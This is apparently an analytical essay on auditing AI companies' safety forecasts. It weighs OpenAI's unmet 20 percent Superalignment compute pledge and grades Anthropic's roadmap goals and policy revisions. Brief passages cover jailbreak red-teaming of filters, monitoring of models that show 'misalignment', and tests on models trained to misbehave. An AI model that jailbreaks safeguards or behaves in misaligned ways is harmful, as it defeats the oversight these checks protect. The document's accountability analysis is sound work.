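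Dario Amodei's forecasts will eventually provide one pair. At the World Economic Forum in Davos, he predicted AI systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027, Gizmodo reported. His forecast for interpretability as reliable as a medical scan has a deadline between 2030 and 2035. He therefore allowed that reliable interpretability might arrive years after the systems it is meant to examine. Someone who only wanted to reassure the public would have avoided that order. But it also supports his essay's argument that interpretability needs urgent work, so it is not a pure admission against interest.

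### Before and after money, votes and listings

Researchers could also follow one company as its incentives change. They would not need to wait for the outcomes, because they could study how the company revises its dates. If an honest forecaster gives the average of the possible finish dates and uses all the available information, later revisions should cancel out over many forecasts:

average of (new date − old date) ≈ 0

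A forecaster who expects a date to move later should already have moved it. Developers who announce the most likely date instead of the average will still move their dates later more often than earlier, as delays come to light. But there is no obvious reason for honest revisions to cluster just after a funding round, when new money should, if anything, pay for more staff and make the dates earlier. A run of postponements soon after investors had paid would therefore suggest that the need for money had made the original dates too hopeful. It would not prove lying, because motivated reasoning might produce the same pattern.

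Among votes on laws, failed bills would best show whether a company shaped its forecast to influence the vote. A company that opposes a bill gains from promising a voluntary safeguard just before the vote, and it loses that incentive once the bill fails. A bill that passes changes the work the company has to do, which gives it an honest reason to revise its schedule. Researchers would also need to compare the company with others that had less at stake in the vote, in case a technical setback delayed everyone.

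Anthropic's listing offers a possible test. The company announced on 1 June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted a draft filing (Anthropic, 2026). Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) took effect before the announcement, on 2 April, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect after it, on 8 July. Both versions include a section on the company's safety roadmap, so researchers could compare the wording and the goals published under each.

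The comparison would be suggestive at best. Anthropic must have been preparing its filing before June, so the April version may already reflect the planned listing. It had also just raised $65 billion, as SAN reported, so the effects of the funding round and the listing are hard to separate. One company with two versions of a policy is also far too small a sample. Nobody has published such a test for a funding round, a vote or a listing. Any such test will have to account for companies choosing when to raise money. They may well do so when the work is going well, in which case the hopeful dates they give investors could be sincere.

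## Comparing public forecasts with private knowledge and spending

Missed dates, one-sided errors and motives don't establish what a forecaster believed. Misrepresentation means that the public statement was more hopeful than the private belief, so the direct test is to find out what the forecaster privately believed.

Such evidence would have helped in the case of Toll Collect, a consortium that was due to start charging lorries on German motorways in 2003. A year later the project was failing and the government was losing 156 million euros a month in tolls. Flyvbjerg and colleagues blame the developers' optimism about their software. Politicians and journalists at the time accused the consortium of deceiving the government and called for a prosecution. Comparing the software team's own schedule from early 2003 with what the consortium was telling ministers might have shown who was right.

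### Where a private belief leaves traces

The best evidence is an internal estimate of the same thing that the company forecast in public. The estimate must predate the public statement, and the person who made the statement must have known about it. A memo from March can't show that a January announcement was dishonest, though it may show that the company should have corrected its forecast then. The two figures must also be of the same kind, because engineers often work out a worst case, and a company isn't lying if it publishes its most likely date instead.

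When an internal estimate passes these checks, it splits the total error in two:

actual ÷ public = (private ÷ public) × (actual ÷ private)

Suppose a company announces that a safeguard will take 6 months, privately expects it to take 9, and finishes it in 18. The slip ratio of 3 (18/6) is the misrepresentation factor of 1.5 (9/6) multiplied by the honest error factor of 2 (18/9). The company did not expect most of the delay, 9 of the 12 months. For a sincere forecaster, the misrepresentation factor is always 1, however late the work is.

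Budgets and staffing are less direct evidence of what a company believes, but they are harder to change than a press release. If a safeguard needs 60 months of one engineer's work and the company has assigned five engineers, it will take a year. An executive who knew both numbers and announced that the safeguard would be ready in six months either expected to add staff or did not believe the date. Low spending can also reflect an honest mistake, because a team that underestimates a task will ask for too little money.

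Testimony can fill the gaps in the documents, but witnesses usually give it after the forecast has failed, when they know how things turned out and may want to blame someone else.

### Sydney, Dallas and ExxonMobil

By the account of the architect's son, Kim Utzon, the published budget for the Sydney Opera House was an eighth of the real one. He concluded that the overrun of about 1,400 percent was really only 100 percent and that "the rest was politics". The published budget was 7 million Australian dollars and the building cost 102 million, so the real budget would have been about 56 million:

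102 ÷ 7 ≈ 14.6 ≈ 8 × 1.8

The true overrun would then be about 82 percent, so Utzon was rounding up. Percentages also make the political part look larger than it was. The published budget was 49 million below the real one, and the final cost exceeded the real budget by another 46 million. Even if Utzon was right, roughly half of the excess surprised the people who knew the real figure. A dated copy of the larger budget would be much better evidence than his word.

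In 1990, *Deception in Dallas*, an article by the economist John Kain, accused the Dallas transit agency of strategic misrepresentation in promoting a rail system. The city's first light-rail line didn't open until six years later, so Kain could not cite disappointing passenger numbers. He had to show that the agency had reason to doubt its forecasts while it was using them. Kain was also a prominent critic of urban rail, which is a reason to check his evidence but not to dismiss it.

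The case of ExxonMobil, the oil company, is much better documented. *Assessing ExxonMobil's Global Warming Projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compares the projections that the company's scientists produced or reported between 1977 and 2003, internally and in journals, with the temperatures that followed. Between 63 and 83 percent of the projections proved accurate, depending on the method of comparison. The average projection was 0.20 degrees Celsius of warming per decade, give or take 0.04, and the projections were at least as good as those of independent scientists.

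In public the company emphasised doubt. In 1999 its chief executive said climate projections rested on unproven models or "sheer speculation". In a 2017 study of 187 documents, Supran and Oreskes found that 80 percent of the company's internal documents acknowledged that climate change was real and caused by humans. Only 12 percent of its advertisements styled as newspaper editorials did so, while 81 percent expressed doubt.

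A company can misstate a private forecast that later turns out to be wrong, so the accuracy of the internal projections matters less to a charge of misrepresentation than their existence. ExxonMobil rejects the accusation. Many of its scientists' results also appeared in public journals, which largely answers a charge of secrecy but does little to answer the charge that the company misled newspaper readers. A harder problem is that a company's files don't show which documents a particular executive had read and believed.

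### OpenAI's Superalignment pledge

No comparable archive exists for an AI developer's safety forecasts. The closest equivalent is the evidence about a pledge OpenAI made on 5 July 2023, when it set up a team to work on superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans). OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) combined a goal with a commitment, and each needs its own test.

OpenAI's Superalignment team aimed to solve the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence within four years. Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, gave the deadline as mid-2027 in an interview with Filan, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*. The plan was to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a human, then have many copies of it work on the rest of the problem. OpenAI called the goal "incredibly ambitious" and wrote that success was not guaranteed,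 so missing it would be weak evidence of dishonesty.

OpenAI committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over four years. (Compute is computing power, in practice access to specialised chips.) Keeping this promise required no discoveries. OpenAI's leaders decided how to divide the company's chips, so they could judge far better whether the team would get its share than whether it would succeed.

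Leike seems to have believed the promise. In posts quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023), he called it the largest investment in alignment ever made and said he was impressed that OpenAI would commit resources on that scale. The announcement also invited researchers to apply for jobs on the team, and those deciding whether to leave another employer had reason to rely on the promised 20 percent.

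### What the team received

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, ten months after announcing it. Sutskever had just left the company and Leike had resigned. Within days, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported in Fortune that the team had never received anything close to 20 percent, citing half a dozen anonymous sources familiar with its work.

OpenAI revised its compute budget every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra capacity in between. According to Kahn's sources, the Superalignment team got far less than 20 percent in the regular budget, and leaders routinely refused its requests for more. Bob McGrew, a vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. The team of about 25 people published some research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model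 to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

Leike gave a similar account under his own name. After resigning, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for compute "over the past few months".

Four people who had worked on or closely with the team told Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz that it had received only 1 to 2 percent of the company's compute, according to passages from their April 2026 *New Yorker* article quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*. A researcher on the team added that most of that compute was on the oldest machines with the worst chips. Researchers believed that OpenAI was saving the better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes.

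The same article contains the closest thing to evidence of a private belief. When Leike complained to Murati, she reportedly told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. Leike told the reporters that the pledge had been "a pretty effective retention tool". His remark shows that OpenAI benefited from the promise, but it doesn't show that anyone made the promise for that reason.

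### What 20 percent could mean

One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI had never explained how to calculate the 20 percent, and that nobody told the team how it would be spread over the four years. The source gave three possible readings.

| Reading of the pledge | Due in the first year | Would 1 to 2 percent have been enough? |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent in each of the four years | 20 percent | No |
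| 5 percent a year for four years | 5 percent | Only if the company's total had grown a great deal |
| 1 or 2 percent for three years, then the rest | 1 or 2 percent | Yes |

The second reading is harder to judge because the figures are shares of different totals. OpenAI promised a share of the compute it had secured by July 2023, whereas *The New Yorker* reported a share of the company's compute, which may have grown since then. If OpenAI's total had tripled, 2 percent of it would equal 6 percent of the July 2023 amount, enough to meet a pledge of 5 percent a year. "Secured" is also ambiguous, since it could include chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.

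On the third reading, the team would have had to wait until the year starting in July 2026 for the remaining 14 to 17 percent. OpenAI might have planned this, since a new team needs time to design large experiments. But if so, it disbanded the team more than two years before the large allocation was due. It could also easily have told the team, which kept asking for chips, that more would come later. None of Kahn's sources described such a plan.

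The wording is also ambiguous about who was to receive the compute. The announcement's subheading ties the 20 percent to the effort that the new team was being created for. Further down, OpenAI dedicates it to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", calls the team its chief bet, and expects many other teams to contribute. Leike was similarly imprecise in his 2023 interview with Filan, saying that the compute was for the team's effort "or to the effort of aligning superintelligence". OpenAI would have kept its word if it had given the full amount to several teams working on superintelligence alignment, but not if it had reached that amount by counting all its work on the safety of ChatGPT, which the announcement listed separately.

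### OpenAI's replies

OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment. Sam Altman, its chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, replied to Leike in a public post, thanking him and saying the company needed to keep improving its safety work to match each new model. They favoured rigorous testing of models under development over theoretical work on future ones. This could mean they had sincerely changed their minds about how best to make AI safe. That would explain why they moved resources elsewhere, but not why the team was short of chips before they changed their minds.

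Five US senators then asked OpenAI whether it would honour the pledge. Their letter, published by Senator Brian Schatz's office, requested the actual percentage of compute going to safety research only if the answer was no. NDTV reported that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied that OpenAI would continue to uphold the promise. This answer meant he did not have to give a number. Kwon also wrote that OpenAI had meant the pledge from the start to cover "safety efforts happening across our company" rather than a single team.

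The letter's description is broader than the 2023 announcement's, because "safety efforts" can include work unrelated to superintelligence. This makes the pledge much easier to keep. OpenAI has bought a lot of computing power since July 2023, so 20 percent of what it had secured by then may now be a small part of its total. If the company counts all its safety work since that date, it may already have used the promised amount. The researchers who were refused chips in 2023 could accept that the pledge had been met in this way and still think OpenAI had misled them.

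### Testimony in the Musk trial

Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of betraying its nonprofit mission went to trial in spring 2026, and several of the people involved testified under oath. Ilya Sutskever said that the Superalignment team had been doing the company's most important work "for the long term", according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*. He also confirmed that he had written a memo to the board in 2023 accusing Sam Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" (Fortune, 2026).

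Murati testified that Altman had told different people opposite things and had at times deceived her, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Former board member Tasha McCauley said the board had "real doubts" about whether it could trust what Altman said. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reported that Altman told the court he considered himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson".

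This testimony is about Altman's general honesty, so it is only indirect evidence about the 20 percent promise. If Altman often told people what they wanted to hear, he is more likely to have approved a promise he did not expect to keep. But even if he habitually lied to colleagues about another subject, that wouldn't show what he believed about chips in July 2023.

Rosie Campbell, who had worked on a different OpenAI safety team, testified that the company became more focused on products and less on research while she was there, Piedmont Exedra reported. Under cross-examination, she agreed that developing commercial AI needed a lot of computing power, but said this was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". Her account fits the claim that products were competing with safety research for chips, but it does not show when the competition began or whether OpenAI's leaders had foreseen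 it when they made the pledge.

The jury found for OpenAI on 18 May 2026 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The verdict does not settle whether OpenAI kept the pledge, because Musk's case was about the company's charitable mission, not how it had divided its chips.

### OpenAI's alignment work in 2026

OpenAI still does alignment research, though without a team of that name. *Hello World*, the first post on OpenAI's alignment blog, refers to dedicated research teams. In 2026 OpenAI also announced a grant for independent alignment researchers and wrote that much of its own effort goes into methods that can keep pace with more capable models. Other signs are less clear. When reporters from *The New Yorker* asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety, a representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing", according to Tech Brew. A representative's confusion is weak evidence about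 what researchers are doing. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that OpenAI also declined to comment on its current approach to aligning human-level AI.

In August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and expanded the monitoring of its most capable models. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (2026) reports that the monitoring adds about 20 percent to the compute used by the work it covers. The match with the 2023 figure is a coincidence. OpenAI has not disclosed what share of its compute the monitored work uses, but if it were 30 percent, the monitoring would use another 6 percent. Because monitoring is a way of catching bad behaviour in existing models, it could count towards a promise to support "safety efforts", but it is a poor fit for a promise to solve superintelligence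 alignment.

The four-year goal does not expire until July 2027. Leike divided an automated researcher's work into running experiments and deciding which experiments would make progress on alignment. By September 2026, according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's agents had become good enough at running experiments that several teams no longer held sessions to solve researchers' technical problems. High-level planning, which is closer to the second kind of work, was still a minimal share of what researchers delegated to the agents. More than half of the agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours also needed some human help.

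Capable agents would meet only half of the goal, since the plan also required that researchers could trust them. According to The Next Web, Altman said in August that the company's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". In *An Alien Mind*, the current chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), called for stronger safeguards and international coordination, which suggests that he does not think the problem is solved.

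### Three readings of the broken or unbroken promise

The evidence supports at least three explanations of what happened to the 20 percent.

| Reading | Facts that favour it | Facts that count against it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's leaders never meant to keep the promise | One source dated the shortages from the start; Murati reportedly called the commitment unrealistic; the pledge helped to retain staff | Leike believed it, and Sutskever made the team's work his main research focus |
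| They meant it, but a leadership crisis got in the way | Five sources said the shortages grew worse after November 2023; the team lost Sutskever's influence | One source said the problem was older; no one has described an earlier period when the team received its share |
| The promise was too vague to break | OpenAI set no yearly schedule or method of calculation; the four years are not over | The subheading linked the compute to the new team; OpenAI could have clarified the terms when the team asked for chips |

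The crisis began in November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman and then had to take him back. Sutskever had voted for the firing and never returned to work at the company. Kahn's sources said he was the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments about compute. If the team's share of compute fell only after he stopped working there, the promise may have been sincere when it was made in July. Leike's phrase "over the past few months", written in May 2024, fits this timing.

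The one source who disagreed said that the shortages had troubled the team from the beginning. The timing matters because a crisis in November can't explain a refusal in September. The other five sources said that the problem "worsened", which implies that it already existed, so the accounts differ less than they seem to. An early shortage would be expected if nobody had meant to deliver, but it could also happen if chips were scarce throughout the company or if most of the allocation was due later. One anonymous recollection is weak evidence for deciding whether the company lied or its plan failed.

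Murati's reported remark could be stronger evidence, depending on when she reached her view. If she thought the pledge unrealistic in July 2023 and told Altman, then he approved a public promise despite a warning from the executive responsible for technology. If she thought so but didn't tell him, he may have made the announcement sincerely. She may also have reached this view only later, after seeing how many chips the company's products needed, and then described it as if it had been obvious all along.

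The vagueness is compatible with the other two explanations. Both a company that never intended to follow through and a sincere one in a hurry would have a reason to leave the terms undefined. Perhaps nobody had calculated anything and 20 percent merely sounded generous, as with the French building budgets Jean Nouvel described.

There is fairly good evidence that the team received much less than its members thought OpenAI had promised. Several people said so independently of the company, one of them by name, and OpenAI has responded by broadening the promise rather than publishing a figure for the team. The evidence about what OpenAI's leaders intended is much weaker.

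OpenAI's internal records could probably show which reading is right, but the relevant ones are not public. The company revised its compute budget every quarter, so it should have made at least one allocation between the pledge in July and the crisis in November. A large or quickly rising share for the team would support the second reading. If the team received 1 percent and the planning documents included no later increase, the first reading would become much more likely. Messages from before the announcement might also show where the 20 percent figure came from.

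### Who speaks, and who stays silent

Most of the named witnesses now compete with OpenAI. Leike went to Anthropic, which Dario Amodei runs, while Sutskever and Murati each founded an AI company. Musk, who brought the lawsuit, had his own AI company. They may all gain if people distrust OpenAI, but some of them left because of the conduct they describe, so their present jobs partly result from what they saw. Sutskever also has an interest in OpenAI's success, since he holds a stake in it worth about $7 billion. In an October 2025 deposition he gave a different reason for leaving, that he had "a big new vision", according to CTech's *Ilya Sutskever breaks silence on OpenAI departure*. His departure is therefore poor evidence that OpenAI had given his team too few chips.

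Anonymous sources are harder to assess, because readers can't check what they knew or whether they had a grievance. Kahn's six sources may also have shared a limited view. A member of the Superalignment team would know how many chips it received, but might not know how much superintelligence research other teams were doing. The sources for *The New Yorker* may include some of the same people, so readers can't safely count the sources in the two reports as ten separate witnesses.

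Leaked documents can mislead too, because the people who leak them choose which ones to release. *The New Yorker*'s reporting drew on Sutskever's memos and more than 200 pages of Amodei's notes, which the two men compiled while they were worried about Altman's conduct. Farrow and Marantz acknowledged that neither collection contained a single conclusive piece of evidence. Someone who wanted to defend Altman could presumably have collected messages in which he supported safety work. A complete set of OpenAI's budgets would be more useful than either collection, because the company drew them up to run its business rather than to argue about its honesty.

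Even full access would not always reveal a single private belief, because people within a company can disagree. In July 2023 Leike apparently expected the compute to arrive, and Murati may have doubted it. If Altman signed off on the announcement without asking either of them, it is hard to say what "OpenAI" believed. The relevant belief is that of the person who approved the statement. A colleague's doubts count against that person only if he heard about them or avoided asking because he suspected the answer.

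Silence from insiders is weak evidence that a company has been honest, even if the law protects them. Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs, their shares in OpenAI or both. Departing employees had been signing agreements that let OpenAI take back their vested shares if they criticised it. Altman said he had not known about this provision and that OpenAI had never used it. The company later promised to stop enforcing most such agreements.

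## Auditing safety goals that were met, moved or withdrawn

Outsiders rarely see internal records such as OpenAI's compute budgets, so most checks on a safety forecast rely on what the company published. An ex post audit compares a forecast with the outcome after the deadline has passed. The auditor needs the original text, because a company that can quietly rewrite a goal can always seem to have met it. The auditor also needs every later revision, with its date and reason, and a test of completion that the company set before it did the work. Someone other than the forecaster has to do the grading.

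Most safety statements fall well short of this. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that people are discussing audits too early, because AI companies do not yet make standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of dated goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy, is the closest to an exception.

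### The roadmap's first eight months

Anthropic set the first goals on 19 February 2026, a few days before a new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) made the roadmap a requirement. The policy describes them as "not hard commitments" but public goals against which Anthropic would openly grade its progress. In the roadmap, though, Anthropic wrote that it hoped and expected to meet the targets "on time or ahead of schedule". The target dates are therefore also forecasts, and missing one is some evidence that the company expected too much.

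Anthropic's archive page, *Previous goals*, preserves the old wording of goals the company has finished or substantially changed, along with its explanations. The table covers the seven goals Anthropic had closed by 19 October 2026. Dates are in 2026 unless marked.

| Goal | Set | First target | Stated confidence | Revisions | Outcome | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose ambitious security projects | 19 February | 1 April | High | None | Two projects begun by 2 April | At most 1.02 |
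| Internal report on data retention | 19 February | 1 April | High | None | Finished 29 March | 0.93 |
| High-security prototype, Phase 1 | 2 April | 15 May | Not given | Moved on 5 May to 30 September | "Broadly achieved" by 30 September | 4.2 |
| Prototype for verifying model outputs | 2 April | 30 September | Not given | None | Finished by 30 September | At most 1.0 |
| Automated red-teaming | 19 February | 1 January 2027 | Moderate | None | Finished 6 October | 0.72 |
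| Roadmap for policymakers | 19 February | 1 July | Not given | None | Declared met 8 July | At most 1.05 |
| Alignment practices | 19 February | 1 October | High for some parts, moderate for others | One condition narrowed on 10 July | Retired 19 October, partly done | None, because never completed |

Judged by the original dates, Anthropic finished the data retention report, the output-verification prototype and the automated red-teaming on time. It may have finished two more goals on time, but it recorded only that it had chosen its projects by 2 April and met the policy goal by 8 July. Phase 1 of the security prototype was 138 days late, and Anthropic never completed the alignment goal. The median slip ratio for the seven goals is about 1, compared with 2.1 for xAI's safety framework.

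Some of these goals, such as writing an internal report, were easy to meet, so meeting them is weak evidence of how well Anthropic forecasts research. The red-teaming goal is better evidence because Anthropic had called it a research problem on which progress might be hard to predict. Anthropic finished it 87 days early, which counts against the idea that all its safety dates are too optimistic, although this is only one case.

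The table also makes Anthropic's record look better than it should, because it includes only closed goals, and late work takes longer to close. Two demanding goals are due on 1 January 2027. One is a system that investigates cyberattacks with little or no human help. The other is a central record of all critical AI development at the company, which AI would search for signs of sabotage or theft. A large package of security improvements is due on 1 July 2027. If all three are late, the company's record will look much worse.

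Anthropic deserves credit for stating its confidence, which few developers do, but it used words instead of probabilities. "Highly confident" might mean 80 percent or 99 percent, so an auditor can notice surprising outcomes but can't calculate whether the company was overconfident.

### The prototype that took four times as long

The security prototype was a small-scale trial of how Anthropic's staff would work under extreme security, with isolated networks and very limited remote connections. Phase 1 was an inventory of the components needed and a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines. On 2 April Anthropic set a deadline 43 days away. On 5 May it moved the deadline to 30 September, 181 days after 2 April. Someone who judged Phase 1 only by the revised deadline would conclude that it finished on time.

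Anthropic announced the delay ten days before the original date and explained that it wanted to move people to its larger package of security improvements, which it thought would do more for safety over the following months. This was a reasonable decision, and it did not make the April forecast dishonest unless Anthropic was already planning the move in April. But Anthropic delayed one goal without bringing forward the larger package's July 2027 date. In October it added the physical security of data centres and the security of its computing platform to the package, which at least made the package more demanding.

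In the same note, Anthropic wrote that early discussions had made it sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it planned to run models in isolated environments "in the near future". The scepticism had helped to justify the delay, but Anthropic was more probably sincerely too pessimistic in May than making an excuse, since it left the doubt in its public archive next to the plan that contradicts it.

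A smaller episode shows why auditors need saved copies. Anthropic first listed the new Phase 1 date as 15 September in the goal's heading. On 29 July it corrected this to 30 September and called the earlier date a typo. A copy of the page from before the correction supports this explanation, because an update note higher up the page already gave 30 September. Without that copy or the archive, an outsider could not have told a corrected typo from a quiet 15-day extension.

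### "Broadly achieved"

In October Anthropic wrote that it believed it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of the high-security prototype. It had listed the necessary controls. It had also gone beyond Phase 1's requirements by building trial environments and running work in them to find out how much they would reduce productivity. It had not focused on physical security, which was part of the wider project, and it did not mention a completed analysis of timelines.

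A strict grader would therefore mark the inventory as done, the analysis of costs as under way and the analysis of timelines as unknown. A generous grader could argue that a working trial counts for more than a written estimate. Anthropic judged in its own favour by writing "broadly", but published enough detail for readers to disagree.

Anthropic reported that it had "broadly achieved the second goal in full", referring to its prototype for verifying outputs. "Broadly" is redundant if the goal was achieved in full. The prototype checks that a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights, which would help to reveal an attacker who had secretly altered the model. This is close to what Anthropic had promised, which was to sign outputs "reliably, provably". However, Anthropic also renamed the project from "provable inference" to "inference verification", explaining that there are several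 ways to get high assurance. An auditor would want to know whether the finished prototype offers proof or only strong evidence.

The goal for automated red-teaming had the clearest test. Red-teaming means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses, in this case with jailbreaks, which are inputs that bypass a model's safeguards. Anthropic already paid outsiders to find jailbreaks through a bug bounty. In February it wrote that it would succeed if its own findings were more substantial in aggregate than those of all the bounty participants. It later compared the automated system with the best human submission on eight questions for each of three generations of its filters. The automated system won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, whereas the bounties ran for weeks or months.

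This is an impressive result, but it doesn't match the February test exactly. The comparison covered only filters for biological weapons, while the goal also included chemical ones. Beating the best human submission on each question is also not quite the same as beating everyone's findings combined, because a crowd might find a greater variety of weaknesses. When Anthropic declared the goal complete, it had published only a summary and promised a longer account later, so readers could not yet check how it had judged which attack was better.

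The policy goal was barely testable. Anthropic promised "ambitious" proposals for managing AI risks "effectively", and in July it wrote that it considered its Advanced AI Framework to meet this description. A critic who found the proposals timid could not prove that the company had missed the goal.

### When the company keeps its own score

Anthropic's record gives two completion dates for the data retention report, 29 March in the update note and 5 May in the status line of its archive. Using the later date raises the slip ratio from 0.93 to 1.8, which would make the report late instead of early.

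The goal had two steps. Anthropic had to finish the report and then, within six weeks, publish a new goal or announce that it would not. On 5 May it announced that it would not, saying that other internal processes would keep the work moving. By the detailed terms, Anthropic met both deadlines. But in the short description at the top of the goal, Anthropic had said it would "set new Frontier Safety Roadmap goals" from the analysis, so a reader who saw only the description would have expected a new goal. The report is internal, so outsiders cannot check its quality.

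An outside grader would probably have caught the mismatched dates, but the Responsible Scaling Policy does not require anyone outside Anthropic to grade the roadmap. The policy provides for an outside review roughly once a year, which covers whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether it achieved good results.

There is a little evidence from outside checks of Anthropic's arithmetic. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report on AI automating research. Anthropic had surveyed staff about how they used its model, and METR found that the company's summary had counted a missing answer as a negative one. This presumably helped Anthropic's case that the model could not automate research. One miscounted answer is much more likely to be accidental than deliberate, but Anthropic had little incentive to double-check an error that supported its conclusion.

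Self-grading has some value. A company hurts its own interests when it admits that it fell short, as Anthropic did with its alignment goal.

### An alignment goal withdrawn after its date

Anthropic trains its Claude models to follow Claude's Constitution, a document describing the character and principles it wants them to have. By 1 October, the company aimed to keep the public version up to date, systematically check its training data against it, and assess its models' behaviour with the help of interpretability research. It also promised to "thoroughly red-team" its arguments that the models were safe. It would probably do this by testing whether its methods could catch models that researchers had trained to misbehave.

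Anthropic retired the goal on 19 October, 18 days after its target date. It reported that the Constitution was up to date and that all its recent system cards (the safety documents it publishes with new models) used evidence from interpretability. It said it had tested its arguments on deliberately misbehaving models, "though not as extensively as we had intended". It had also run the check on training data, found nothing that its existing reviews had missed, and stopped running it routinely.

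The shortfall was in an area where Anthropic had been more confident. In February it had high confidence in the parts of its alignment assessments that did not depend on interpretability, including most of the red-teaming, and only moderate confidence in the interpretability work. By its own account, the interpretability work went better, which is the reverse of what its stated confidence would suggest. But its goal for interpretability, a "meaningful signal" beyond what other methods provide, was vague, and interpretability evidence can appear in every system card without adding much to what those methods show.

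Stopping the data check is easier to defend. The check kept finding nothing, which is a reason to spend the effort elsewhere, and Anthropic could not have known in February that this would happen. But the company controlled how much red-teaming it did, and it gave no reason for doing less than it had intended.

Anthropic labelled the goal "retired", though an outside grader would probably have called it "partly met, then withdrawn". The company had said in the policy that it would try not to weaken goals simply because it could not achieve them, and it explained that it wanted more time to consider which alignment goals are most effective. Under the February policy, Anthropic must discuss any failure to meet a roadmap goal in its risk reports, so the next report should show whether it counts this as a failure. The roadmap still lists "consistently implementing systematic alignment audits"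 among what the company expects to have accomplished by the time AI can automate research.

An earlier edit to the same goal weakened its deadline through a small change in wording. Anthropic had promised to update the public Constitution within 90 days of "relevant internal updates". On 10 July it changed this to within 90 days of deploying a model trained on the new version, and called the edit a clarification. Suppose staff rewrite the Constitution in January and deploy the first model trained on it in June. The public version would have been due in April under the old wording, but is due in September under the new one. The new rule does have a sensible purpose, since the public mainly needs to know what shapes the models in use.

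### Changing a commitment before it binds

The Responsible Scaling Policy itself has changed more than any goal on the roadmap. Anthropic published the first version in September 2023. Its central promise was not to train or deploy more capable models unless adequate safeguards were in place, which meant pausing if the safeguards were late. Such a promise requires nothing of the company until a model becomes dangerous enough to trigger it, so the company can revise the promise many times before anyone can test whether the company would have kept it.

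Version 2.0, from October 2024, kept the promise but changed some related terms. Anthropic extended the usual maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six. It stopped specifying tests in advance, because it said its best tests changed too often, and instead required an argument that a model was far enough from a dangerous threshold. It also turned a threshold for AI systems that can copy themselves and survive on their own into a "checkpoint", which prompted more evaluation but no longer automatically triggered stronger safeguards. But it added a threshold for AI that can speed up AI research.

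Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025 and narrowed the range of company insiders against whom Anthropic's next security standard had to protect its model weights. Eight days later, Anthropic released the first model to which it applied that standard. The company may have had good technical reasons for the change, but the timing invites suspicion, and the same change would have been more convincing if Anthropic had made it well before the release.

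In version 3.0 of its policy, effective 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped the unconditional promise. The policy now lists the company's own plans in one column and recommendations for the whole industry in another. Security against theft by very well-resourced attackers, for example, is an industry recommendation. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" these recommendations "unilaterally". In its own column, it promises research projects on security, better monitoring, alignment assessments and reports.

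Anthropic's stated reason was a collective action problem. It argued that the risk to society depends on what every developer does. If a careful company stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace of development, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

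Anthropic has kept part of the pause, but only for two situations. It promises to delay if it is clearly ahead of every competitor and cannot show that catastrophic risk is contained. It also promises that if every competitor with comparable models has strong safeguards, it will delay until its own match theirs. It warns that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. The first in particular may never occur, because several companies are releasing models of similar strength.

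A critic would read this as a way to escape the promise. Anthropic already had competitors when it made the pledge in 2023, so it could have foreseen the argument about them. The original pledge was valuable because Anthropic would keep it when others did not. A promise to pause only when pausing would do little harm to its competitive position is much weaker. For two and a half years, the original pledge may also have helped the company recruit staff and win governments' trust, and Anthropic can't give those benefits back.

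Anthropic's defenders can fairly argue that in 2023 the company could reasonably hope rivals would adopt similar policies or governments would require them, and that its estimate of those chances may have fallen since. A company that has lost faith in a promise also does less harm by withdrawing it openly than by keeping it on the website and breaking it under pressure. Both arguments are compatible with a sincere pledge. The revision is therefore only weak evidence that Anthropic misrepresented its intentions in 2023, but strong evidence that outsiders should discount such promises.

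### Signs of an honest revision

Four questions help to distinguish an honest revision from an attempt to avoid a commitment. How close was the change to when the old term would have applied? Did the company notify people who were relying on that term? Could it have given the same reason at the start? Did it replace the old term with something equally demanding?

| Change | Timing | Notice | Was the reason available earlier? | What replaced the old term |
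|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 of the security prototype delayed | 10 days before the date | Yes | Probably not, if priorities really changed in spring | The same work, due 138 days later |
| Alignment goal retired | 18 days after the date | None before the date | For the data check, no; for the reduced red-teaming, Anthropic gave no reason | A promise to keep the Constitution current, with new goals possible later |
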